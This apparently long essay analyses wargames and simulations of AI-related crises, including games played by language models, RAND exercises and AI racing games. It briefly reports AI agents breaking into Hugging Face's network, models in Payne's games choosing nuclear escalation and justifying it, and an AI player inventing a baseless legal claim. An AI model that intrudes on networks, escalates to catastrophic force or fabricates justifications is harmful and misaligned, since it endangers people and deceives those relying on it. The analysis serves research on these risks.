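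League and Dawson haven't shown that objectives are the cause either. They played only a few runs of each version. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, having no stated goal and no menu, and they say they don't know which mattered. Some of what Claude wrote in Payne's games does support their explanation. It justified pressing its advantage by citing its role as aggressor and a line in the scenario about an opportunity that might not return. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

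League and Dawson propose a small experiment that would settle part of this. Researchers would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the game states a goal and whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves. With about 100 runs of each of the four resulting versions of the game, researchers would probably detect a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 50% between any two of them.

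| Where nuclear use is common | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In all four versions | The model's own tendencies, or the scenario they share |
| Only when the game states a goal | The objective |
| Only when players choose from a menu | The menu |
| Only with both a goal and a menu | The combination, so each looks harmless when tested alone |

Payne's territory rule should be a third factor, because a player can learn from it that escalation is advantageous even without a stated goal. Adding it would double the number of runs to about 800, which a computer could still handle easily.

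None of these versions could test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because every player would have had the same training. To test it, researchers would need to train copies of one model further on different collections of texts, one of which might be rich in accounts of ceasefires and tolerable defeats. If the copy trained on that collection used fewer nuclear weapons than the others in the same game, the training data would be at least part of the cause.

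### An AI-played Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights.

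The organisers told the model which Russian institutions should carry most weight, with Putin's regime first. They also set a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. On each turn the model had to produce a single national decision, which could include several actions.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found much of the result credible. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI player sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way. It also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing and others feared losing the argument in public, which is the kind of split a good human Red team aims for. The model also invented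 a legal justification for the platform, and the attachés had to debate how to answer a baseless but plausible-sounding claim.

The specialists found the AI player less volatile than they expected the Kremlin to be. It never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin telephone another leader, and never responded far out of proportion to NATO's actions. One specialist called it logical and measured, which he did not consider typical of Moscow. Its Russia also worked too smoothly, with no shortages, corruption or bad information passed up the chain of command. Some of its moves had no obvious purpose, such as proposing a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment.

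The model also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it based a "safety zone" around the platform on a 1974 maritime convention. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. A game master had checked the model's output only for obvious errors.

Wolfe attributes the AI player's caution partly to the escalation penalty, which fits League and Dawson's view that the rules of a game drive escalation. Payne's rules rewarded severity and his models turned to nuclear weapons, while George Mason's rules punished severity and the AI player never threatened to use them. But the two games also differed in the model, opponent, scenario and form of the moves, so the comparison only suggests that the rules made the difference. The George Mason game also had no human Red team to compare with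 the AI player. Its reviewers could judge whether the AI player behaved like the Russia they knew, but not whether Russia would act that way.

The institute had earlier found an AI team too cautious in a different way. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game that adapted the Stanford crisis. One American committee consisted of people and the other of GPT-4, and institute staff playing China responded to each separately. The people threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended defensive measures and high-level diplomacy. China backed down against the people, but against GPT-4 it attacked two Taiwanese island groups to prepare for an invasion.

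Each committee played once, and the Americans who played China had heard some of the human committee's discussions, so the results don't establish that firmness works or that AI restraint invites attack. GPT-4 looked timid in this study, but in much the same crisis in the Stanford experiment, it was about as aggressive as the experts once the researchers had it write out the team's conversation. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence about AI players in general.

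### Forecasting people and forecasting advisers

AI players could help forecast what people will do in a crisis and what AI systems will advise them to do. The case for using them to forecast what people will do is weak so far. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They would rather use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' likely questions and sort through notes after the game.

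The evidence that AI players agree with people is thinner than it may appear. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in AI simulations leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a regional war, rather than when their state is collapsing. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people, but may have brought the same assumptions to both. To rely on the agreement, researchers would need separate teams to run the human and AI versions without seeing each other's results.

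League and Dawson also found signs that models repeat history. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. This tendency could make an AI player look very accurate when researchers test it on past wars, yet leave it useless for a crisis without precedent. Crises involving AI have few precedents, so a good score on past wars would be poor evidence that a model can forecast them.

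Forecasting how AI advisers will behave is more promising, because the model is then the subject of the study instead of a substitute for a person. League and Dawson want to widen the definition of wargaming to include such forecasting, since officials will increasingly decide with AI assistance. If a government knows which model a rival consults, it might learn something by asking that model the same questions. But this works only if the version, instructions and information are close to those the rival uses. Payne expects newer versions to replace his models soon, and they may behave differently.

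An adviser also has a different job from a leader. Payne's models had to choose an action every turn, whereas an official advised by a model can ask for options, ignore most of them or ask again. How people respond to advice matters as much as the advice. The European Leadership Network worries that people who receive it will become complacent, and games played only by models can't measure that.

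Jaffer and Jones provide a little evidence about how AI advice might affect human players. GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human committee had not considered. In the debrief, committee members said they would have considered such suggestions and would often have adopted them. AI advice in that game would therefore most likely have given the committee more options rather than pushed it towards war. GPT-4 also did not answer some of the questions put to it. A better experiment would randomly assign an AI adviser to half of the expert teams and compare the two groups' decisions.

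Under the four labels, the main findings of these games all count as untested. No government has let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Russia has not anchored a platform off Svalbard. The false report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 counts as an omission from Payne's games and League and Dawson's, which examined aggressive choices rather than factual errors. Wolfe recorded milder factual errors, about Polish gas and the maritime convention, which a better check would have caught. But her report came out in June 2026, after the ship incident, so it can't count as a hit.

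## How games squeeze time and leave out phases of a crisis

Human experts can rarely spare more than a day for a wargame, and often only an afternoon, so organisers pack days of events into a few hours of play and start partway through the crisis or stop before it ends. Two copies of a language model, by contrast, can play a nuclear crisis for 40 turns without a break.

A wargame can leave things out without being flawed. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that every wargame simplifies reality, and that a designer who includes too much can obscure what the sponsor wanted to study. He would ask whether a missing feature matters to the game's purpose. In games about AI, time usually does matter, because the organisers often want to know how speed affects people's decisions.

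### A week in two hours

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise lasts two hours and has two turns, set about a week apart, so events move about 84 times faster than in real time. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, with 13 players in the second run. Each turn takes about an hour, which gives each of 13 players about four and a half minutes to speak. If the briefing and questions take 15 minutes of that hour, each player has about three and a half minutes.

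The figure of 84 is an average, because the compression is uneven. The players hold two meetings at ordinary speed, and the organisers skip the other 99% of the week. In a real crisis, officials would spend those hours phoning their counterparts, waiting for lawyers, sleeping badly and changing their minds, while investigators worked out what had happened. In Robot Insurgency, players who ask in the first turn who carried out the attack get the answer at the start of the second. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

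Games also leave out fatigue. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke, who said that "nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under" in combat. The Stanford briefing describes the American crews as overworked, but the experts reading it were presumably rested, and a tired deputy secretary might well have chosen differently.

A game can reveal bureaucratic obstacles if the organisers include the procedures. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency discovered that it had to ask formally for federal help. But in a two-hour exercise, the discussion usually moves on once the cabinet decides something, as if the decision had already been carried out, which makes governments look faster than they are.

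The short format may also make players bolder. In a two-turn game, a player who asks to wait for better information uses up half of her decisions. Schneider's American players usually opened with cautious steps to gain time, but a two-turn game leaves little room for that. Nobody seems to have run the same AI scenario at two lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown. A short session may affect experienced people more, since Green's two groups of professionals needed more time than his students did.

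### How much time players think they have

Players also act on their own idea of how much time the crisis allows, which may have little to do with the time available in the session. The clearest example is RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it.

In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players, again advising the president, had to judge whether either claim was true.

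The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Players who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about the technology's safety than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Many players also suggested investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, some of it classified.

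Everyone had the same briefing, which specified 12 months, but they still disagreed about how much time was available. Rubel draws on the wargaming scholar John Hanley, who lists available response time among the aspects of a conflict that may be too poorly understood to model. Writing a deadline into a scenario therefore doesn't necessarily settle how urgent players will think it is.

A sense of urgency may make officials more aggressive, or officials who already favour a hard line on China may be more inclined to believe that time is short. RAND could separate these explanations by telling half the groups that China is 12 months from AGI and the other half that it is five years away, while keeping everything else the same.

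The exercise also made it easy to recommend urgent action, because players could propose bypassing the usual procedures without dealing with any of the people who run them, such as a lawyer who says the order is illegal or a committee chair who wants a hearing. The finding that advice depends on how much time people think they have is untested. Checking it would require records of what individual officials advised in a real case and how long they thought they had.

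### Pauses that machines would not allow

Turns also distort time in the opposite direction, because the fighting stops between them and everyone can think. People wouldn't have that time if machines were doing the fighting.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face sent about 70,000 messages and files. If they sent them all during the three days of the attack, they averaged about 16 a minute. At that rate, they would send nearly a thousand during an hour-long turn, in which each of 13 players spoke for less than five minutes.

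In a turn-based game with fast machines, the organisers can make the machines wait while the players think, which gives the players more control than they would have in reality. Or the control team can announce what the machines did during the pause, but then the players lose control because the organisers decided they would. RAND's 2020 finding that machine speed caused inadvertent escalation may have this second problem.

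The Naval War College recently tried a more ambitious approach, though for ordinary naval warfare. Its Global 21 game, played for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, was the largest in its history, with over 700 participants. Global 14, in 2021, had more than 475 (Defense One, 2021). Global 21 ran for 20 hours a day over nine days, a total of 180 hours.

*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) explains why even this game had trouble with its turns. In the college's traditional games, players write orders, adjudicators act as the "competent subordinate commanders" who carry them out, and experts decide who won each fight. Much of this happens overnight, and the players see the results before their next move.

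The college added Virtual Wizard to Global 21, a set of detailed simulations that helped decide when forces found and tracked some of the surface ships. Such software needs exact positions, courses, speeds and salvo sizes, which admirals planning a campaign don't provide. It also needs people to make decisions while it runs. Supplying these details and decisions filled the pause between turns, and some of those choices belonged to the players.

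The organisers appointed a few players as Battle Watch officers, who followed the simulated battle minute by minute with the adjudicators and made tactical decisions within the orders the commanders had already given. Afterwards, analysts had to separate the watch officers' decisions from the commanders' to avoid crediting admirals with choices the officers had made for them.

This is the best available model for a game about machine speed, because one small group plays continuously while another plays in turns, roughly as a real headquarters works. But it was expensive. According to the organisers' list in the article, published by the maritime security centre CIMSEC, the simulations required more computing power, secure networks, floor space, and staff who understand both the software and the weapons. The software covered only one part of the fighting, so simulating two fleets of autonomous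 weapons would presumably cost far more.

Compton and his co-authors also warn that the tools can shape the game. If a simulation takes an hour to run, designers may set the length of turns to suit the simulation rather than the players' decisions. Rubel calls a defect in the simulation that corrupts cause and effect a "game artifact". When Blue waits an hour because a computer is slow, the wait is such an artifact, and nobody should report it as a finding about delay in war, unless the designers had decided beforehand to simulate that kind of delay.

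### Which phases the games play

A crisis can be divided into eight phases: warning, the first incident, attribution, domestic politics, bargaining, limited force, major war and the ending. Real crises don't follow this order neatly, and domestic politics continues throughout, but the list makes it easy to see which phases games cover only lightly.

The table covers three of the Iran games and the main games on AI. P means players made decisions in that phase, S means the organisers supplied it in a briefing or script, and a dash means it played little or no part. Some entries are judgement calls. For example, the CNAS players carried out the first attack themselves, but only after the control team urged them to.

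| Game | Who acts for the other side | Warning | First incident | Attribution | Domestic politics | Bargaining | Limited force | Major war | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2009 | People | S | S | – | – | P | P | – | – |
| Brookings 2012 | People | S | S | S | – | P | P | – | – |
| CNAS 2019 | People | P | P | – | – | P | P | – | – |
| RAND 2020 | People | S | P | – | – | P | P | – | – |
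| CSIS 2023 | Script | P | S | – | – | P | P | P | – |
| Stanford | Script | P | S | – | S | P | P | – | – |
| Robot Insurgency | Script | – | S | P | P | – | P | – | – |
| Cyber Surprise | Script | P | S | P | – | – | P | – | – |
| European exercises | Script | P | S | – | P | P | – | – | – |
| Two Moonshots | Script | P | – | – | – | P | – | – | – |
| George Mason | AI model | S | S | – | – | P | P | – | – |
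| Payne | AI model | P | P | – | – | P | P | P | P |

Players can use limited force in ten of the twelve games but have to work out who attacked them in only two. Almost none of the games cover major war, and the CSIS players made only one round of choices after the large-scale attacks began. No game with human players continues to the end of the conflict. Payne's AI players could end a war by surrendering, but none did.

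The column on bargaining overstates how much bargaining the games allowed. In the CSIS and Stanford games, players could choose diplomacy, but they had nobody to negotiate with. They could send a message, and then the game moved to the next part of its script.

### Starting late

Organisers have good reasons to skip the run-up to a crisis. Downes-Martin and colleagues list a clear and credible "Road to War" briefing among the marks of a good game, and playing out the run-up would take time the sponsor wants for the crisis itself. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, says their aim is preparedness, not prediction. Starting on the day after an attack makes sense if the aim is to find out which powers and plans officials lack at that point.

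But a game that opens with an attack can't show that anyone could have prevented it. Its findings will lean towards better responses, such as backup systems and faster attribution, because players can affect only the response. In the break-ins of 2026, the decisions that might have made the most difference came earlier and were fairly ordinary. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, and Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly. None of the exercises put a player in charge of a test that hadn't yet gone wrong, so this point is scored as an omission.

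A late start can also make the crisis itself seem more likely than it is. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants in all, in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic. The organisers chose that accident, so its appearance in all ten exercises is no evidence of how likely such a pandemic is.

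The Day After format once dealt with this better. RAND used it long before the AI exercises. *Strategic Information Warfare*, a RAND report, describes six runs of a game, in changing versions, about a conflict between Iran and the United States set around 2000. RAND first developed the format to find out which policy options people in Washington favoured. Over time, its purpose seems to have shifted towards making players look back from the day after a crisis to the day before and ask what would have helped. In the AI exercises, this backcasting is optional.

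### Scripted escalation

In half of the games in the table, a script decides what the other side does, which is normal practice. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a paper for the US Navy on how professional games fail, calls a game healthy if it meets its objectives, but adds that a healthy game can still have harmful side effects. A script that always escalates helps an organiser bring every team to the same crisis on schedule, but it also means nobody can learn what restraint would have achieved.

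Suppose a real rival would calm down 50% of the time if Blue held back, but only 20% of the time if Blue struck. Restraint would then raise the chance of a calmer outcome by 30 percentage points. If the game's rival is scripted to escalate whatever Blue does, that chance is zero either way, so restraint appears to make no difference. The organisers fixed that result when they wrote the script, so they haven't measured it.

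The CSIS games worked like this without the players' knowledge. A player who tried diplomacy in the first round saw missiles in the second and might reasonably have concluded that diplomacy had failed. By the third round, when the group that knew less about Purple's AI chose harder strikes, everybody had seen gentler methods fail twice. Both groups might have behaved differently against an opponent who sometimes responded to restraint.

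The RAND exercises have a milder version of the same problem, because the players' advice in the first turn doesn't affect what happens in the second. The accidents in the Stanford and Hoover games also happened regardless of what the players had recommended.

The games still show what players chose at a given moment, which is what most of the organisers wanted to know. But how often these crises got worse is not evidence that AI crises tend to escalate. A script in which the other side always backed down would be just as misleading, because bold players would win every time.

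### Stopping early

The benefits of a bold move often come before the harms. Suppose sabotaging a rival's AI system gains 10 points immediately but carries a 40% chance of retaliation three weeks later that loses 40 points. Over the whole crisis, the sabotage loses 6 points on average, because the expected loss from retaliation is 16. In a game that ends after a week, it gains 10. Thoughtful players will still worry about the retaliation, but they won't experience it, and analysts comparing the teams' results won't see it.

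This matters most in Cyber Surprise, where many players favoured sabotage and the exercise ended before China could answer their second decision. Real officials might be just as bold, because they also give less weight to distant consequences, but the players' choices are not evidence that the sabotage would work.

Stopping early can also hide the harm done by caution, for instance if a rival uses a lull to rearm. Which harm is greater depends on the crisis, and a short game can't show which. The Global 21 organisers found that the importance of a decision may become clear only several turns later, by which point a two-turn game would be over. This delay was one reason the AI tools they tried were better at describing the game than at analysing it.

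The 2009 Brookings game covered eight days, but in the 2026 war with Iran, the ceasefire, the blockade and the long deadlock all came after the eighth day.

### What the remedies cost

Longer games squeeze time less, but they leave expert time for fewer games. Thirteen players in a two-hour exercise use 26 hours of expert time. Over five eight-hour days they use 520, which is enough for 20 short exercises. In Robot Insurgency, only one group in four noticed that the rogue agents had probably compromised the communications networks. If that rate held, there would be a more than 99% chance that players in at least one of 20 short exercises would notice the problem. But short exercises wouldn't show what happens in the third week of a crisis. It seems sensible to use many short games to find out what people overlook, and a few long ones to find out where their decisions lead.

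Smaller groups need less time. Downes-Martin and colleagues limited their own discussion teams to eight people because, in their experience, anyone beyond that adds time without contributing much. With eight players, an hour-long turn gives each of them seven and a half minutes. But a smaller group also means a cabinet with fewer departments, and it may leave out the one that would have objected.

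Organisers can also put fatigue back into a game. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes an annual crisis simulation at the Patterson School of Diplomacy, in Kentucky, that subjects students to stress, incomplete information and lack of sleep. Few cabinet members would agree to those conditions, and students may be acceptable substitutes for some purposes, but Schneider's comparison of undergraduates with senior practitioners did not cover sleep-deprived players.

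The best way to reproduce bureaucratic delay in a game is to have players actually carry out the procedures that cause it. Rubel points out that players who sit in separate rooms and communicate through a network are exercising command, not simulating it, because they have to pass information and orders to each other. An organiser could put the cabinet, the intelligence agencies and an AI company in different rooms and time how long it takes to get an answer to a question. This takes more rooms, more staff and several more hours, and someone has to make sure that the delays come from the people and not from faulty equipment. The Global 21 organisers recommend a time-stamped record of every decision, which would help measure the delays and requires few extra resources.

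A continuous clock is justified in fewer cases. The Global 21 organisers would use detailed simulation only where the research question depends on outcomes that human adjudicators can't credibly produce. A clash between two sides' autonomous weapons probably meets that condition, but a cabinet's debate about a cyberattack doesn't.

If a game includes the warning phase, the players might prevent the crisis. That would be a useful result, but the game would not show how they would respond to the crisis itself. The organisers could record what the players did to prevent it and then ask them to assume that their efforts had failed. Another option is backcasting, in which players finish the game by working out how the crisis could have been prevented. This takes only some time at the end, but players who already know what went wrong will find prevention easier than it would have been beforehand.

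People, rather than a script, can control the rival, but then each team faces a different opponent. A branching script, in which the rival's behaviour depends on what the team did, is a compromise, but it leaves few teams on each path. If the rival could react in two ways to each of two moves, Stanford's 48 teams would spread over four paths with about 12 teams on each, too few to detect anything but very large differences. One random split might be better. Half the teams would face a rival that eases off when they do and half a rival that never does, and the organisers would see how quickly each group noticed how its rival behaved.

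Organisers could study how wars end by starting a separate game on day 100, with both sides tired and committed. Normally the control team would have to invent the first 99 days, and its guesses would shape everything that followed, but the Iran war provides real events to start from. An institute could start from the situation in December 2026, with the strait closed, the blockade in force and Iran holding to its seven conditions, ask people to play both governments, and publish the findings while the talks are still deadlocked.

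## What players assume about the other side's restraint

In a game that began from the deadlock over Hormuz, the Iranian team would have to judge how much more force Washington was prepared to use, and the American team would have to judge what might persuade Tehran to reopen the strait. Neither team would have much evidence. People in this position tend to assume the other side will act as they would, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging.

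Assuming that the other side will show restraint also misleads professionals outside games. On 19 September 1962, when the first Soviet missiles had already reached Cuba, the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles there because this would break with Soviet practice and carry too much risk.

### How the error arises

Players who represent the rival get a briefing on its forces and aims, but they have to supply its reasoning themselves. Inventing the countries, as CSIS did, doesn't solve this. Lin-Greenberg (2022) also used invented states in *Wargame of Drones*, and he acknowledges the worry that players will make their own assumptions about the rival's identity and capabilities. To limit this, he gave them background on both countries' forces, politics and diplomatic partners before play. A team that hears only about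 "Purple" may still picture China, and the organisers then can't tell what the team assumes about China.

Players also bring their professional rules into the game. Some of Lin-Greenberg's teams, made up of people with American military experience, had to respond after a missile killed four of their airmen. Nobody used words such as "reprisal" or "vengeance", and he suggests that training in the law of armed conflict may be the reason. An officer with that training who plays an enemy general may well give the general the same scruples.

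Players also don't lose real ships when they misjudge an enemy. They may lose an argument in the debrief, but if the other side follows a script, they may never learn that they were wrong. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timelines may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis, though experts generally take games seriously because they may one day have to run a similar operation.

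Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, can produce too much trust or too much fear. A cautious official will expect caution from her counterpart, as the American players in the 2012 Brookings game did when they took Iran's threats for rhetoric. An official who would use a decisive lead to dominate a rival will expect the rival to do the same. In the Two Moonshots exercises that Predd and colleagues ran for RAND, some players urged an aggressive response because they feared a lasting Chinese lead. They may have been right about China, but they had no way to check this in the exercise.

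### Nuclear restraint in Cold War games

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. He found that the players decided against launching nuclear attacks because they wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, and thought conventional weapons would work better.

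Only the fear of retaliation is a belief about the enemy. The other reasons describe American officials, and in these games Americans usually played the Soviet side as well. If they gave the Soviet side their own worries about reputation, it would have shown restraint for reasons that real Soviet leaders may not have shared. In a 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise plan, which the Polish government published in 2005, Soviet-led forces answered an imagined NATO nuclear strike on Poland with nuclear strikes across West Germany and its neighbours. The plan doesn't show what Soviet leaders would have decided in a real war, but its writers clearly didn't think nuclear weapons had to be avoided in all circumstances.

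Mirror-imaging can also give the right answer. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's political and military games in the 1950s, says that many of RAND's nuclear theorists had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War. Few of them took nuclear war lightly, although their thinking also depended on whether they saw it as possible, probable or almost inevitable. Soviet leaders had lived through the same war, and they never used nuclear weapons in combat. An American who assumed that Soviet leaders were similarly horrified would have made a good forecast without knowing much about the Soviet Union.

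The United States has not used nuclear weapons since those games, even in the wars it lost, so Pauly's finding counts as a correct prediction. It was easy to get right, because few real crises have been as severe as the ones in the games.

### Confidence in a successful hack

The nuclear games in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) show a more dangerous kind of confidence. They were designed to test three rival ideas about cyber weapons aimed at nuclear command systems. A government unsure whether its own systems are safe might strike first before it loses them, or it might hold back. A government sure that its hacking will work might instead attack the rival's nuclear forces.

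Some teams had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command networks, and some learned that their own networks had a weakness. The players worked in small groups with cabinet roles. Schneider told The Record that she generally uses groups of four to six, which may include a finance minister alongside the head of state. Schneider and her colleagues mainly found that misplaced confidence drives escalation more than fear does. They also found that teams that knew of a weakness in their own networks became more willing to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

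Together, these results are worse than either one alone. A government that attacks a rival's nuclear forces after hacking its command network is betting that the rival can't retaliate. But a rival that suspects its network is weak may already have arranged to retaliate without orders from the top. Suppose planners correctly assume the rival will retaliate whenever it can, but believe a hack will prevent this nine times in ten when it really does so six times in ten. They would estimate a 10% chance of retaliation when it is 40%.

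A rival's restraint depends on how it has built its networks as well as on its leaders' temperament. The paper *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Networks that are complicated or mix different functions raise the risk of unintended escalation. A player who considers only the other leader's appetite for risk will miss these dangers. No real crisis has tested these findings.

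### Drones and a strike called off

Lin-Greenberg asked why states respond so differently to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. Real events have tested his main finding. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Two cases can't show that the crew made the difference, so the study ran seven games with 28 players, randomly assigned to teams of three to five. Each team acted as a military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunian soil. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12, lost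 with the four people aboard. The briefings were otherwise identical.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended air strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams moved flights away from the border, condemned Katunia at the United Nations, put forces on alert or flew a show of force. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the three teams that recommended strikes had a 1 in 35 chance of being exactly the three that had lost a crew. That is strong evidence for so few games, but with only four drone teams, the real share of drone teams that would favour strikes could still be substantial.

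The players' discussions suggest why they responded less harshly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite more attacks. On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar scenario and a list of five responses. They too chose harsher responses after losing a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had survived.

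Nobody played Katunia, so every team had to guess how it would react. A player who had lost a drone thought that Katunia would certainly respond to any strike. On one of the teams that had lost a crew, a player warned that retaliation might lead to war, but his teammates outvoted him. They chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace to avoid "flaring things up", relying on Katunia to recognise that the strike was limited. Lin-Greenberg left the enemy out because judging a contest between two teams can introduce the researcher's bias, but this meant that nobody could tell the players if they had misread Katunia.

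Lin-Greenberg's argument that removing people from the battlefield may help states avoid escalating was on record before the event that tested it. He wrote about the games for War on the Rocks in January 2019 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*), and the argument appears in CISAC's *Game of Drones* (2019), Stanford's notice of a talk he gave on 4 April.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due because about 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that having someone aboard would have made a "big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also attributes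 the restraint to the aircraft having no crew. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at an American P-8 flying nearby with about 35 people aboard.

The games were clearly right about this outcome, but restraint was less certain than they implied. None of the drone teams proposed strikes, while the real government came within minutes of launching them and held back only because one official changed their mind. The 2023 case in which Russian pilots brought down a drone over the Black Sea supports the finding more strongly.

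The other half of the finding, that officers want to strike after losing a crew, is less secure. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. Lin-Greenberg cites the large American mobilisation that followed, but President Nixon never ordered a strike. President Kennedy didn't order one either when a Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba in 1962. Lin-Greenberg's teams were advising a commander, and presidents may be more cautious than their planners. Both cases came long before the games, so they don't count for scoring, but they are a reason not to assume a president would follow the players' advice.

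American restraint may also encourage rivals to shoot down more drones, if they learn that Washington won't fight over one. Lin-Greenberg says another of his games showed this effect. At a later talk, reported in Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. He also accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a harsher response, and that this would happen sooner if the country had few drones. A rival therefore can't be sure how many drones it can shoot down before provoking that response.

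### Games about racing to build advanced AI

In games where companies and governments race to build advanced AI, a player's decision to slow down depends heavily on whether the others would too. The best known of these games is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes tabletop play that supports the growing alarm that unchecked competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology.

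Players represent at least four governments or technology companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris, set in 2026, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. So the American team learned about China's limits from an organiser's judgement, as players of the Sigma games learned about North Vietnam's.

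In 2024 the designers published what facilitators learned from running 43 games. The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. These findings are recurring patterns drawn from the facilitators' experience, not a count of how many games ended in a race.

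The racing is weak evidence because the game simulates race-like conditions. The designers also want to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which is a reasonable aim for teaching but gives them a reason to prefer stories in which racing ends badly. The lessons players draw about racing depend on what the rules reward, as a simple example with two companies shows. Each number is the value of an outcome to the first company.

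| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p to the company on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A company that is 60% sure its rival will slow down will therefore race, and one that is 70% sure will slow down, although both would like everyone to slow down. If both race, each will think it was right not to trust the other.

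Now suppose the rules make racing against a slower rival worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any value of p, so trust makes no difference. Organisers who score a game this way will see players race every time, but only because of the scoring.

Trust becomes harder as the number of players grows. If a company has three rivals and thinks each is 85% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all three will do so is only 61%. Assuming that even one racing rival spoils the benefit of slowing down, the payoffs in the table imply that the company will race unless it is at least about 87% sure that each rival will slow down.

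RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about how AGI would affect relations between states. Players act as national leaders who must develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND offers its lessons about the "potential behavior of nations" as a starting point and does not claim to forecast that behavior. Nobody can check the lessons against what states do after deploying AGI until a state has deployed it.

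### Racing and restraint in 2026

The companies raced in 2026 but also stopped parts of their work several times. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and testing without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model within a week of restarting its largest planned run, so the summer pauses look more like repairs than a decision to stop racing. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause and gave no end date.

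The likely motive was fear of their own systems rather than new trust in each other. Suppose the company in the example above comes to see racing as one point worse, whatever its rival does, because its own agents might break into somebody's network. Racing is then worth p + 1, so slowing down is better once p exceeds one-third, and the company needs only half as much trust in its rival as before. A game in which the AI systems always do as they're told can't produce this change, however well the players act.

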